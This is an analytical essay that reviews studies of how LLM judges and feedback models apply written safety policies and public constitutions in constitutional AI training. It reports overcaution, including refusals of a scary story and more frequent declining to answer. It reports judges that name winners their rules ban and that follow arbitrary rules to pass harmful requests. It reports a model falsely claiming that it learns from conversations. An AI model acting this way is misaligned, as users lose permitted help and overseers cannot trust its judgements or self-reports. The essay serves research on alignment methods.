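Alloula and colleagues found that verdicts changed much less. They gave 13 judges a definition of unsafe content with five categories: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. Neutral information about most of these counted as safe. One amended version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a listed topic unsafe, so that even a request for resources on self-harm would count as unsafe. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, a judge that followed the amended definitions would have changed more than 15 per cent of its verdicts, but the judges changed 5 per cent on average. That figure includes any verdicts that would have changed on a rerun with the same definition, so the true response may be smaller still.

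Removing the definition changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. This alone could mean that the judges agreed with the definition or that they ignored it, as with models A and B. The results with amended definitions suggest that they ignored it, because the judges kept most of their verdicts even when the definition no longer supported them.

The researchers describe this as a contest between a prior and new evidence. Safety training gives a judge a strong expectation about which content is unsafe, and a written policy has to overcome it. In an invented example, a judge starts at odds of 99 to 1 that a message about self-harm is unsafe, and the amended policy counts as evidence of 10 to 1 that it is safe. The odds fall to 9.9 to 1, so the judge is still 91 per cent confident that the message is unsafe. Had it started at even odds, the same policy would have left it 9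 per cent confident.

A test of this explanation removed the word "safe" from the task. Judges received the same five topics and rules but had to sort messages into category 1 and category 2. Their response to the amended definitions more than doubled. For the version that relaxed self-harm and tightened sexual content, balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts (the average of the accuracy on each category, so that guessing scores 50) rose from 57.5 to 68.1 per cent. Across all the datasets and both amended versions, the neutral labels scored higher in eight of ten comparisons. But when judges assessed answers as well as prompts under the stricter version, balanced accuracy on the multilingual set fell from 68.4 to 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing.

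One experiment used a rule that classed any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most judges followed it, even when that meant labelling harmful requests from the multilingual set as safe. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15 and 45 per cent of the harmful requests wrong under this rule.

A strong prior alone does not easily explain this result. Most of the judges would label a harmful request safe under a rule about ball games, but resisted a modest amendment to an ordinary safety policy. One possible reason is that judges treat an amended policy as the one they learned because the two look alike, whereas a rule about ball games resembles nothing they were trained to apply. If so, judges would probably also miss what is different about public constitutions, which tend to read like the documents companies already use. Nobody has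 tested this conjecture on a constitution.

### Reversing the standard

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model usually failed to reverse its verdict when a written criterion was reversed. The study used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, for which clinicians wrote the grading criteria, and answers from Gemma and Llama models. Mistral-7B rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then judged whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. Its verdict reversed as expected for 16.8 per cent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 per cent of Llama's.

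The judge rated 82.4 per cent of Gemma's answers and 64.7 per cent of Llama's as meeting neither the criterion nor its opposite, and it almost never rated an answer as meeting both. It was strongly biased towards "no", and this bias outweighed the wording of the criterion.

Some of those double refusals may have been correct. If a criterion requires the right starting dose of a drug and its reversal requires a wrong one, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. The hand inspection checked that the criterion's meaning had been reversed, but not that the correct verdict had been.

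The judge's weakness is another reason to be cautious about blaming the text. In a companion experiment, the researchers kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7 per cent of 493 cases and both backwards in 17.8 per cent. A judge this weak would do badly on any inversion test, however closely its verdicts tracked the wording of the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues argue that limited capacity does not explain their findings, but a study with one judge of this size cannot settle that. They also report no rerun rate.

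Preference pairs are closer to what a feedback model handles in constitutional training. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 165,888 of them, each with two answers to a question such as whether family is important. The answers differed in their values, their style or both. The judge also received a profile of an imaginary user, based on responses to the World Values Survey, and had to choose the answer that this user would prefer. Because the imaginary users had opposing values, the correct choice for the same question depended on the profile, as in an inversion test. A judge that ignored the profile would be right about half the time.

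The best judge's accuracy rose from 42 per cent without a profile to about 75 per cent with the full one. This is clear evidence that text can change preference labels, so premise 3 cannot be true in its absolute form here either. But if a judge follows the profile on a share f of the pairs and is right half the time on the rest, its accuracy is f + (1 − f)/2. An accuracy of 75 per cent would then mean f = 0.5, so even the best judge would have followed the profile on only half the pairs.

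Judges did far better when given only the parts of the profile relevant to the question, with accuracy above 99 per cent. The figure is partly a product of the design, since the study kept only questions on which GPT-4.1, a strong model, chose perfectly with exactly that information. Still, the fall from 99 to 75 per cent suggests that judges have trouble finding the relevant lines among about 200 statements of a user's values. A developer who shows the feedback model an entire constitution at once may have the same problem. The 2022 method avoids it by showing one principle at a time, though often not a relevant one.

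Ghate and colleagues also tested the judges without a profile. The judges favoured secular answers over religious ones and gave little weight to national pride or respect for authority. Most favoured long answers, and several favoured formal and difficult ones. In a set of pairs where one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the judges chose the style match by a margin of 33 percentage points when the prompt did not say which mattered more. A feedback model's bias towards a certain style might therefore override a public principle about values, and people reading the constitution would have no reason to expect this.

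Clifford and colleagues come closest to the ordinary use of a written constitution, since their judges chose between two answers by consulting a list of principles. Lists with different content reproduced human preferences about equally well. The judge that read the original lists matched the human choice 64.5 per cent of the time, and the judge that read the refined ones 65.5 per cent. This could mean that the judge relied mostly on its own judgement rather than on the list. But equal accuracy does not show that two lists produced the same labels, because two judges that are each right 65 per cent of the time may agree on as few as 30 per cent of the pairs.

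### Why the results differ

The judges in these studies changed anywhere from almost none to more than two thirds of their verdicts. Part of the spread comes from how settled a judge's verdict was beforehand. Alloula and colleagues found independent evidence for this when they explained unfamiliar terms in the prompts without changing the policy. Judges changed about twice as many verdicts on prompts with slang and events from after July 2024, which were not in most of the judges' training data, as on prompts with older regional expressions.

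Feedback models' priors seem easier to shift on moral and cultural questions than on safety. The judges in *EVALUESTEER* leaned secular by default, but their accuracy was only one or two points higher for users with secular profiles than for other users. Companies train their models hard on what counts as harmful and probably less hard on whether religion is important in life. If so, the public may be able to influence labels more on contested values than on safety.

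The size of the policy change also matters. The lenient policy in the study by Weng and colleagues relaxed the threshold for every kind of risk at once. The amended definition that moved self-harm and sexual content changed two of five categories and left the rest in familiar form. Softening a single verb changed few of any judge's verdicts. These results would make sense if judges pick up the general drift of a text better than its details. That would be a problem for deliberation, since much of what citizens argue over is detail.

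Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges that adapted most to new definitions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least. The strict-to-lenient test used different models from the same two companies, and again the Claude model's judgments changed least, while those of the OpenAI models changed a great deal. Two studies are too few to establish a company pattern, but both indicate that the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of text. A judge's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks did not predict how well it adapted, so a developer cannot pick a responsive feedback model by choosing the most accurate one.

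A model's size alone does not determine how reliably it responds to principles either. GPT-5.6-sol responded to the lenient policy and stayed steady under rewording, as a feedback model should. But when Kim and colleagues renumbered their scales, the change disrupted a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) more than its 27-billion-parameter relative on four of five benchmarks.

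Specialized training may help more. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports that conventional reward models, which learn to score answers from a fixed set of preferences, often struggle when the prompt contains a principle from outside that training. A model trained specifically to apply stated principles did better. Developers may therefore be able to fix feedback models that neglect the text, but they have to check for the problem first.

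The form of the verdict also affects the outcome. A judge that leans towards "unsafe" or "criterion not met" can give that answer to every item, whatever the policy. A feedback model that has to choose between A and B cannot reject both, so its default preferences show up in other ways, such as favoring longer answers. The word "safe" also kept some judges from changing their verdicts. Pairwise labels without such a loaded word may respond more to the principles than the safety studies suggest. Results from Ghate and colleagues tentatively support this, but no team has given the same judges the same principles in both formats.

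Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim about feedback models. It is close to true for some combinations of model and principle, most clearly when a judge with firm safety training receives a small amendment to a familiar policy. Whether it is true of a given public constitution depends on which model applies the text, what the text requires and how far that departs from the model's defaults.

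None of these teams measured preference labels under a constitution that the public wrote. Ghate and colleagues used preference pairs, but with profiles of imaginary users, and Clifford and colleagues tested principles that came from language models. The safety studies changed policies that researchers wrote, and asked for verdicts on single items. To fill this gap, researchers could take the principles from the 2023 exercise and the answer pairs used in training, and record the labels with each principle, without it, with its opposite and with a paraphrase, running every condition more than once.

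The way organisers select public principles makes the inversion test especially important. The 2023 exercise kept statements that people in every opinion group supported, and few of these will add anything new for a model that has already learned to be polite, honest and balanced. Including them would probably change few labels even if the feedback model followed each one. The statements most likely to change its labels are those on which people's judgements differ from the model's, and selecting for consensus tends to remove them before training begins.

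## What decides when the text does not

Even a feedback model that responds to every principle must decide whether a principle applies to the two answers, what its words mean in that case, and which principle prevails when two favour different answers. Citizens can settle some of these questions in the constitution but never all of them, and the feedback model's training or the developer's instructions settle the rest. Premise 4 is that these sources determine the labels. How far that is true depends on how often the constitution leaves these questions open and on which source then settles them.

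### Whether a principle applies and what it means

Models agree fairly well about whether a principle is relevant. When Clifford and colleagues asked models whether a principle applied to a comparison, two different models gave the same answer about 83 per cent of the time, while one model asked twice gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time. The gap was wider when the question was which answer a relevant principle favoured, with 73 per cent agreement between two models and 81 per cent for one model asked twice.

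Sometimes none of a constitution's principles applies to a pair of answers, so the label cannot reflect the constitution. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used the 21 opening statements from the 2023 public exercise as principles, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply each one separately to pairs of answers from two public datasets. In 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either all the principles that applied favoured the same answer, or none applied. Adding principles would reduce the number of pairs to which none applies, but Buyl and colleagues expect that it would also create more conflicts.

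Even a relevant principle may give little direction, and He and colleagues single out phrases from the 2023 exercise such as "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable". They also tested a firmer text by giving GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm and rank that duty above obedience. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, two passengers insisted on going to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that longer confinement might do more harm. The laws rank the duties but don't define harm, so what happened to the passengers depended on how GPT-4 interpreted that word.

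Longer documents have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1 per cent of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 per cent. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the answers, with an average of 72.25 per cent.

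That average overstates how much they share, because evaluators who flagged answers at random would often agree too. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three evaluators flagged about 40 per cent of the answers on average. Two evaluators flagging at random at that rate would both flag an answer 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both pass it 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree 52 per cent of the time. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With observed agreement of 0.7225, kappa is (0.7225 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

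Zhang and colleagues wrote their test requests to force a choice between two values, so the three evaluators would probably agree more often on everyday requests. Some of the disagreement may also be random variation, but the researchers read through the cases and attribute most of them to different interpretations. One user wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements. Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude Sonnet 4 passed an answer that o3 failed for lacking a disclaimer. A developer who wanted a lenient or a strict reading of the document could not get one just by choosing between these models.

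### Weighing "be accessible" against "be precise"

Suppose a public constitution has one principle favouring accessible answers and another favouring precise ones. A user asks what a 30 per cent chance of rain means. Answer A is that it will probably stay dry, but a coat is sensible for a long day out. Answer B is that measurable rain falls at a given spot on 30 per cent of the days with this forecast. To leave interpretation aside, assume that everyone agrees on how each answer scores out of ten on each principle.

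| | Accessible | Precise | Total, equal weights | Total, 60:40 for accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Answer B | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

If accessibility has weight w and precision has weight 1 − w, A scores 4 + 5w and B scores 9 − 4w, so A wins whenever w is above 5/9, or about 0.56. The constitution is equally consistent with weights of 0.5 and 0.6, so a feedback model could follow both principles and still have to choose the winner itself.

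The 2022 method shows the feedback model one randomly drawn principle per pair, so the number of similar principles on the list acts as a weight. If the list contains one principle about accessibility and one about precision, the feedback model picks the accessible answer in about half of the pairs like this one and the precise answer in the other half, and the preference model learns to score the two kinds of answer about equally. If the list contains three principles about precision and one about accessibility, precision gets roughly three quarters of the labels. Anyone who merges near-duplicate principles therefore changes their weight.

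A developer who shows the feedback model several principles at once leaves the weighing to the model. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that names a winner the criteria do not determine, without stating the extra assumption behind it. They tested for it with pairs of answers to simple tasks, scored on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. The judges received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, so they did not have to read the answers. They were also told that an answer won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to reply that the result was undetermined. The rule banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

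Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got every clear win and every tie right. On the 1,345 conflicts they named a winner anyway, from 9 per cent of the time for Mistral-Small-24B to 81 per cent for GLM-4-9B. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers, 577 verdicts across the six models still favoured the same answer. All 577 went to the answer that was better on more criteria, although the instructions had banned deciding by majority. Many other verdicts depended on position. On 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the same position before and after the swap.

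If feedback models treat a constitution this way, two principles about brevity and format could together outweigh the safety principle of a citizens' panel that considers safety more important than anything else. In training, a feedback model also has less room to abstain than these judges had, because it has to divide its probability between A and B. The closest it can come to "undetermined" is a label of 0.5.

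Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts. But a judge can only follow a rule that someone has written. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves and had the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified, it named a winner in 176 presentations, and in 119 of those it did not state its assumption. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

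An explicit rule also leaves the model to judge how well each answer meets each criterion. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of answers on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, and showed each pair to the models in both orders. Even with the rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 usable verdicts, and the small Qwen3.5-9B did so in 25 of 29. Both models applied the rule correctly, but to their own assessments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which differed from the raters'.

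### A constitution and its applier

Clifford and colleagues conclude that one can evaluate a constitution only together with whatever applies it. They separate the model that votes on a pair under each principle from the procedure that combines the votes. Besides the majority vote and the language model that reads the whole list, they tried a ranking in which the most reliable relevant principle decides.

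The choice of procedure affected the verdicts. The language model and the majority vote agreed 73 per cent of the time with the original principles and 78 per cent after the researchers refined them. The accuracy figures help to explain the rise. With the original list, the majority vote matched human choices 60.7 per cent of the time, almost four points behind the language model. With the refined list, it matched them 64.6 per cent of the time, less than a point behind. The language model had apparently been compensating for weaknesses in the original list that the refinement reduced.

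Better drafting did not make different models interpret the principles the same way. After the rewriting, agreement between models on which answer a principle favoured rose by less than one percentage point, and agreement on whether the principle applied fell by about two. Clearer principles may make the method of combining votes less important while leaving the choice of feedback model as important as before. Principles written by citizens might give different results. But people who approve a constitution without knowing which model will apply it have approved only part of what determines the labels.

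### Where the defaults come from

A feedback model's default preferences do the least damage where they already agree with the text. Buyl and colleagues asked several models simply which of two answers was better. On pairs where every opening statement from the 2023 exercise either favoured the same answer or was indifferent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the other answer only 7 to 9 per cent of the time. Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, did so in half to two thirds of cases. Choosing between these two as the feedback model would have mattered a great deal wherever the text had little effect.

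Some of these leanings appear to begin in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten widely used reward models, another name for preference models, by having them score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models built on Meta's Llama did. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher and tended towards "freedom". The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama showed the same difference before any training as assistants.

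Christian and colleagues then trained preference models from both families on identical data with identical settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even that many did not close the gap between either family and models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This matters for public constitutions because the feedback model and the preference model that learns from its labels both start from a pretrained model. Even if the labels followed the public's text exactly, the preference model would still have its own leanings. In the 2022 method, each principle produced only about 11,400 labels. However, labels aimed at one value would probably shift a model faster than the general-purpose data in this experiment, and one-word answers are a narrow test.

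Post-training also affects the stances a model takes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on contested topics at many points during training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, mostly determined these stances. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot). The same model became 15 points more supportive after training on Alpaca (synthetic instructions).

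Preference training, where a constitution's labels take effect, usually changed models' stances less. Most shifts were under 15 points, although one algorithm made answers on climate change 27 points more supportive. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the data, where the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs that contrasted strongly, preference training did change the models' stances. The developer decides how the candidate answers are generated, and if both answers take the same view of immigration, a public principle on the subject can have little effect on the model, however well the feedback model applies it.

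Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training data from survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and varied one group's share of the data from 0 to 100 per cent. On questions the data covered, the trained models were more one-sided than the data. A modest majority of labels for one reading of a principle could therefore become a larger majority in the finished model's behaviour.

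Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the leanings. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data restored an even split. Preference training on balanced data with direct preference optimisation, a common method, left models close to where they had started, and a strongly one-sided model needed a clear majority of opposing examples. If a model already leans one way before the public's principles reach it, balanced labels may not be enough to correct this. Leanings also passed to models that learned from another model's answers, even when those answers contained no explicit opinion questions.

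The developer's prompt is the easiest of these influences to change. Adding one rule and changing the output format reduced GPT-6.1-sol's unsupported winners from 176 to none. Retraining the model would cost far more, and replacing its pretraining data would cost even more.

None of these experiments traces a preference label made under a constitution to a particular stage of training, and the source of a feedback model's defaults probably depends on the kind of model. The 2022 method typically used a pretrained model without assistant training, so its defaults came from pretraining and from the worked examples in the prompt. A finished assistant used as a feedback model also reflects its post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that where specifications gave ambiguous guidance, Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI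 and xAI efficiency. The companies differ in both pretraining and post-training, so this pattern cannot separate the effects of the two, but it does show that the choice of company affects how the gaps are filled.

### Cultural defaults

Pretraining data contain much more material about particular cultures than the data used in later training stages. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had a model label 5.6 million items from commonly used datasets. About 65 per cent of a multilingual pretraining collection had cultural content, against 12 per cent of a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, 18 per cent of one for preference training and under 1 per cent of one for reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the researchers sampled the pretraining collection to include many languages, labelled only the prompts in later datasets, and found that human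 annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. But if post-training rarely covers how, say, respect for elders works in Lagos or Seoul, a feedback model interpreting "respectful" there will rely mostly on what it learned in pretraining, where Western and English-language material is over-represented.

A constitution could correct for this or make it worse. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) argues that a constitution written within the culture that dominates the training data may entrench that culture's values. The study compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree most about them, with those of 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked 14th. On most questions, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the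 countries' average answers.

Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as a father asking how to respond to a son who has come out as gay, and added that the user was writing from one of twelve countries. Claude changed its tone but rarely changed its position.

The study cannot show that the constitution caused any of this, because it included no version of Claude trained without one. Pretraining, human feedback and the constitution may all have contributed. The text was also less one-sided than the argument implies. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) lists the principles of Anthropic's 2023 constitution, including one that calls for the response least likely to offend "a non-western cultural tradition of any sort". Claude's behaviour fits that principle if a model can satisfy it by being tactful without changing its advice. Citizens who wanted the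 advice itself to vary would have to write that explicitly.

Pourdavood also offers an explanation for Claude's extreme answers that counts against the view that the text is decorative. A principle that asks for the "least discriminatory" response sets no limit on how tolerant an answer should be. Each label favours the more tolerant of two answers, however tolerant both already are, so training may push a model past the position of any real society. If that is what happened, the extreme answers came from the wording of the principles, and more moderate wording might have produced a different model.

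### Whether judges are a fair comparison

Defenders of public constitutions can reply that all law leaves discretion to judges, and that a statute is not decorative just because a court must decide what "reasonable" means. Buyl and colleagues draw this parallel using the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that rules either apply or do not, while principles have a "dimension of weight" that someone must assess in each case. Lawmakers also often leave language open on purpose, according to He and colleagues, because a vague clause can win votes that a precise one would lose and can be easier to apply to unforeseen circumstances. Similarly, people writing a public constitution can all support "be respectful" even if they disagree about particular cases.

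Anthropic took a version of this position when it replaced its list of principles with a document that favours judgement over strict rules. Its *Claude’s values across models and languages* accepts that no document can anticipate every value that might arise in millions of conversations.

The reply succeeds against the claim that discretion alone makes a text decorative. Replacing the feedback model with people would not remove discretion either. Buyl and colleagues found that when all the principles favoured the same response in a pair, human annotators chose the other one in 29 per cent of cases in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other. Those annotators had not been working from the principles, and GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured, so the figures measure disagreement with one model's interpretation as much as arbitrary human choices.

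The comparison with courts is weaker for what happens after a decision. He and colleagues list several limits on judicial discretion. Courts follow precedent and canons of interpretation, appeal courts review how lower courts read the law, and judges can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to guide anyone. Legislatures and agencies can also clarify a text that courts find hard to apply. Constitutional training, as they describe it, has no equivalents, and their proposals include refining the rules and adding fixed instructions for interpretation.

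Even when a feedback model writes out its reasoning, a citizen whose principle lost to another has no right to see it and nowhere to appeal. One person would need about 3,000 hours to check the 182,831 harmlessness labels in the 2022 method at one minute each. A trial court's bad ruling binds the parties until someone overturns it, but a feedback model's mistaken reading can, as Buyl and colleagues point out, spread at once across millions of conversations.

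Most court rulings never go to appeal either, but the possibility of appeal still matters because a judge who may have to answer for a ruling has to give reasons for it. The difference between courts and feedback models is therefore arguably more than one of degree. A legislature that dislikes how a court has read its statute can also see the ruling and pass a new law. Citizens who have written a principle can do the same only if someone shows them how the feedback model has been applying it.

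## The model trained on a publicly written constitution

People who write principles for an AI model presumably care more about how the finished model behaves than about labels. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they trained one model on the public's text and another on Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues then compared the two models. OpenAI's later public survey, by contrast, ended in proposed amendments to a document. The comparison by Huang and colleagues is the closest published work to a direct test of whether public authorship is decorative.

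### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched them to the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter drew a lot of spam. In the instructions, the organisers told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab".

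Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. To discourage duplicates and nonsense, the organisers required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

Huang and colleagues call the score that ranked these statements group-aware consensus, or GAC:

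GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every opinion group g

Here P(agree | g, s) is group g's estimated rate of agreement with statement s. The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees and 0 if any group has no supporters. Polis sorted the voters into two groups, so a statement needed support of about 85 per cent in both to reach the cut-off of 0.723.

Multiplying the probabilities protects the smaller group. Polis put 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, though these sizes can only be approximate because they add up to more than the number of participants. A statement with 95 per cent support in the large group and 50 per cent in the small one would have 79 per cent support overall, but its GAC would be only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475.

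There were too few votes to justify a cut-off with three decimal places. Each of the 275 statements received about 139 votes on average, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group. With 49 votes, an estimate of 85 per cent support has a standard error of about five percentage points. The median GAC was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so a second sample of Americans would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

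Most statements had wide support. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the share of votes that agreed and the share that disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with, for example, 85 per cent agreeing, 10 per cent disagreeing and 5 per cent passing. They take this to suggest that public input could rise above partisan divides. Another explanation is that many statements, such as those favouring honesty and respect, would be hard for anyone to oppose.

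### What the organisers decided

Huang and colleagues are open about how many decisions they took themselves, and for most of them they describe an alternative.

| Decision | What the organisers did | An alternative they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI | Explain the subject more fully before asking |
| Opening examples | Wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's list | Use no seeds, which confused participants in the pilots |
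| Length | Stopped at 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's list | Match the number of principles, or keep every statement |
| Repeated ideas | Merged them | Leave repeats in, as Anthropic's list does |
| Weight | Gave every principle the same weight | Draw principles more often if they have more support |
| Training prompts | Reused the harmful prompts from the standard procedure | Write prompts that suit the public's principles |
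| Conflicts between principles | Left them to the model | Seek more human input on trade-offs |

The seed statements probably mattered more than the organisers thought. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that the seeds had a material effect, since the pool grew to 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But nine of the 21 seeds appear in the final constitution, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements from participants. Those nine include five of the seven seeds inspired by Anthropic's list. For example, the principle on "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination" repeats a seed exactly.

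Participants might well have proposed the ideas in these statements without help. Still, part of the overlap between the two constitutions consists of Anthropic's own ideas, which it supplied as examples and participants then voted for.

Seed statements on contested subjects did worse. The organisers included statements on protecting free speech, prioritising marginalised communities and correcting historical injustice, and two opposing statements, one ranking the common good above individual liberty and the other ranking liberty first. None of these reached the constitution, which was close to inevitable under a rule that required about 85 per cent support in both groups.

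Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the public constitution's 75 principles beside the 58 in Anthropic's own. The two overlap by roughly half. The researchers estimated this by summarising each principle in a word or two, looking for matches and settling doubtful cases by discussion, such as whether a principle against sexual harassment matches one against "harassing" responses.

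The public's list has more on objectivity, balance and access for people with disabilities, and over half of its principles encourage good behaviour rather than discourage bad. Anthropic's list has four principles on avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, a subject the public's list doesn't cover. Anthropic's also has about fifteen on the dangers of an AI with ambitions or an identity of its own, while the public's has only a few lines on this, including a request for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

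### Two models and one difference

The organisers trained both models by the 2022 method, with the same pretraining data, human helpfulness data, harmful prompts, number of training steps and random seeds (numbers that fix a computer's random choices). The only difference was the list of principles. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product from 2023, to check that their training had worked.

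| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge questions (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Row headed "Harmfulness" (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The near-identical scores on knowledge and mathematics show that the public's principles did not damage the model's abilities. They are weak evidence of whether the public's text influenced the model, because neither constitution concerns algebra or history.

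The last row is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues label it inconsistently. The table calls it harmfulness, the discussion calls it harmlessness, and the discussion then concludes from it that people found the model trained on Anthropic's list slightly more helpful. If high scores mean harmless answers, Anthropic's list produced the safer model. If they mean harmful answers, the public's list did. The difference is small in either case. Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert into expected win rates:

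1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

A gap of 22 points means raters chose one model over the other about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call the difference barely statistically significant and treat the two models as equivalent.

The clearest difference was in social bias. BBQ, a test of stereotyping, includes questions that can't be answered from the information given. For example, one might describe an old man and a young man at a bus stop and ask which of them forgot his ticket. A model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution had a lower bias score than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories. The gap was largest for disability, which Huang and colleagues connect to the public's principle on accessibility.

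The nine categories are not independent, because all the scores come from the same two models and a general change in how a model handles uncertain questions would affect every one. If the two constitutions had made no difference, the chance of one model coming out ahead in all nine would therefore be higher than the 1 in 256 expected for independent categories. Such a general change is quite likely here, since the model trained on the public's text declined to give opinions more often, and declining is the unbiased response to a question without enough information. Its lower scores may therefore owe more to the principles on objectivity than to those on discrimination.

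OpinionQA compares a model's answers to US opinion polls with the answers of groups from "very conservative" to "very liberal". Neither constitution made the model noticeably closer to one side than the other. But although a broad sample of Americans wrote the public constitution, the model trained on it gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of every group. The researchers think this is probably because it refused more often. The result fits the participants' votes for a balanced assistant, since such an assistant does not answer polls the way a person does.

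### Signs of the public's wording

Some of the best evidence that the text mattered comes from the example conversations. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts they expected the two models to answer differently.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's list explained at length why it was not, while the other model replied that it had no view on "controversial claims". The model trained on the public's list also supported a ban on dogfighting, while the other apologised and changed the subject. The public's principles on facts and objectivity could explain the moon landing answer, but the dogfighting answer is harder to trace to a particular line.

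Other answers follow the wording in ways the public can hardly have intended. One principle favours the response that is "least scary". It probably came from people who find AI unsettling, but the model trained on the public list refused to write a scary story, while the model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on the public list answered "Absolutely!" and said it grew smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's list answered, more accurately, that it did not learn from conversations.

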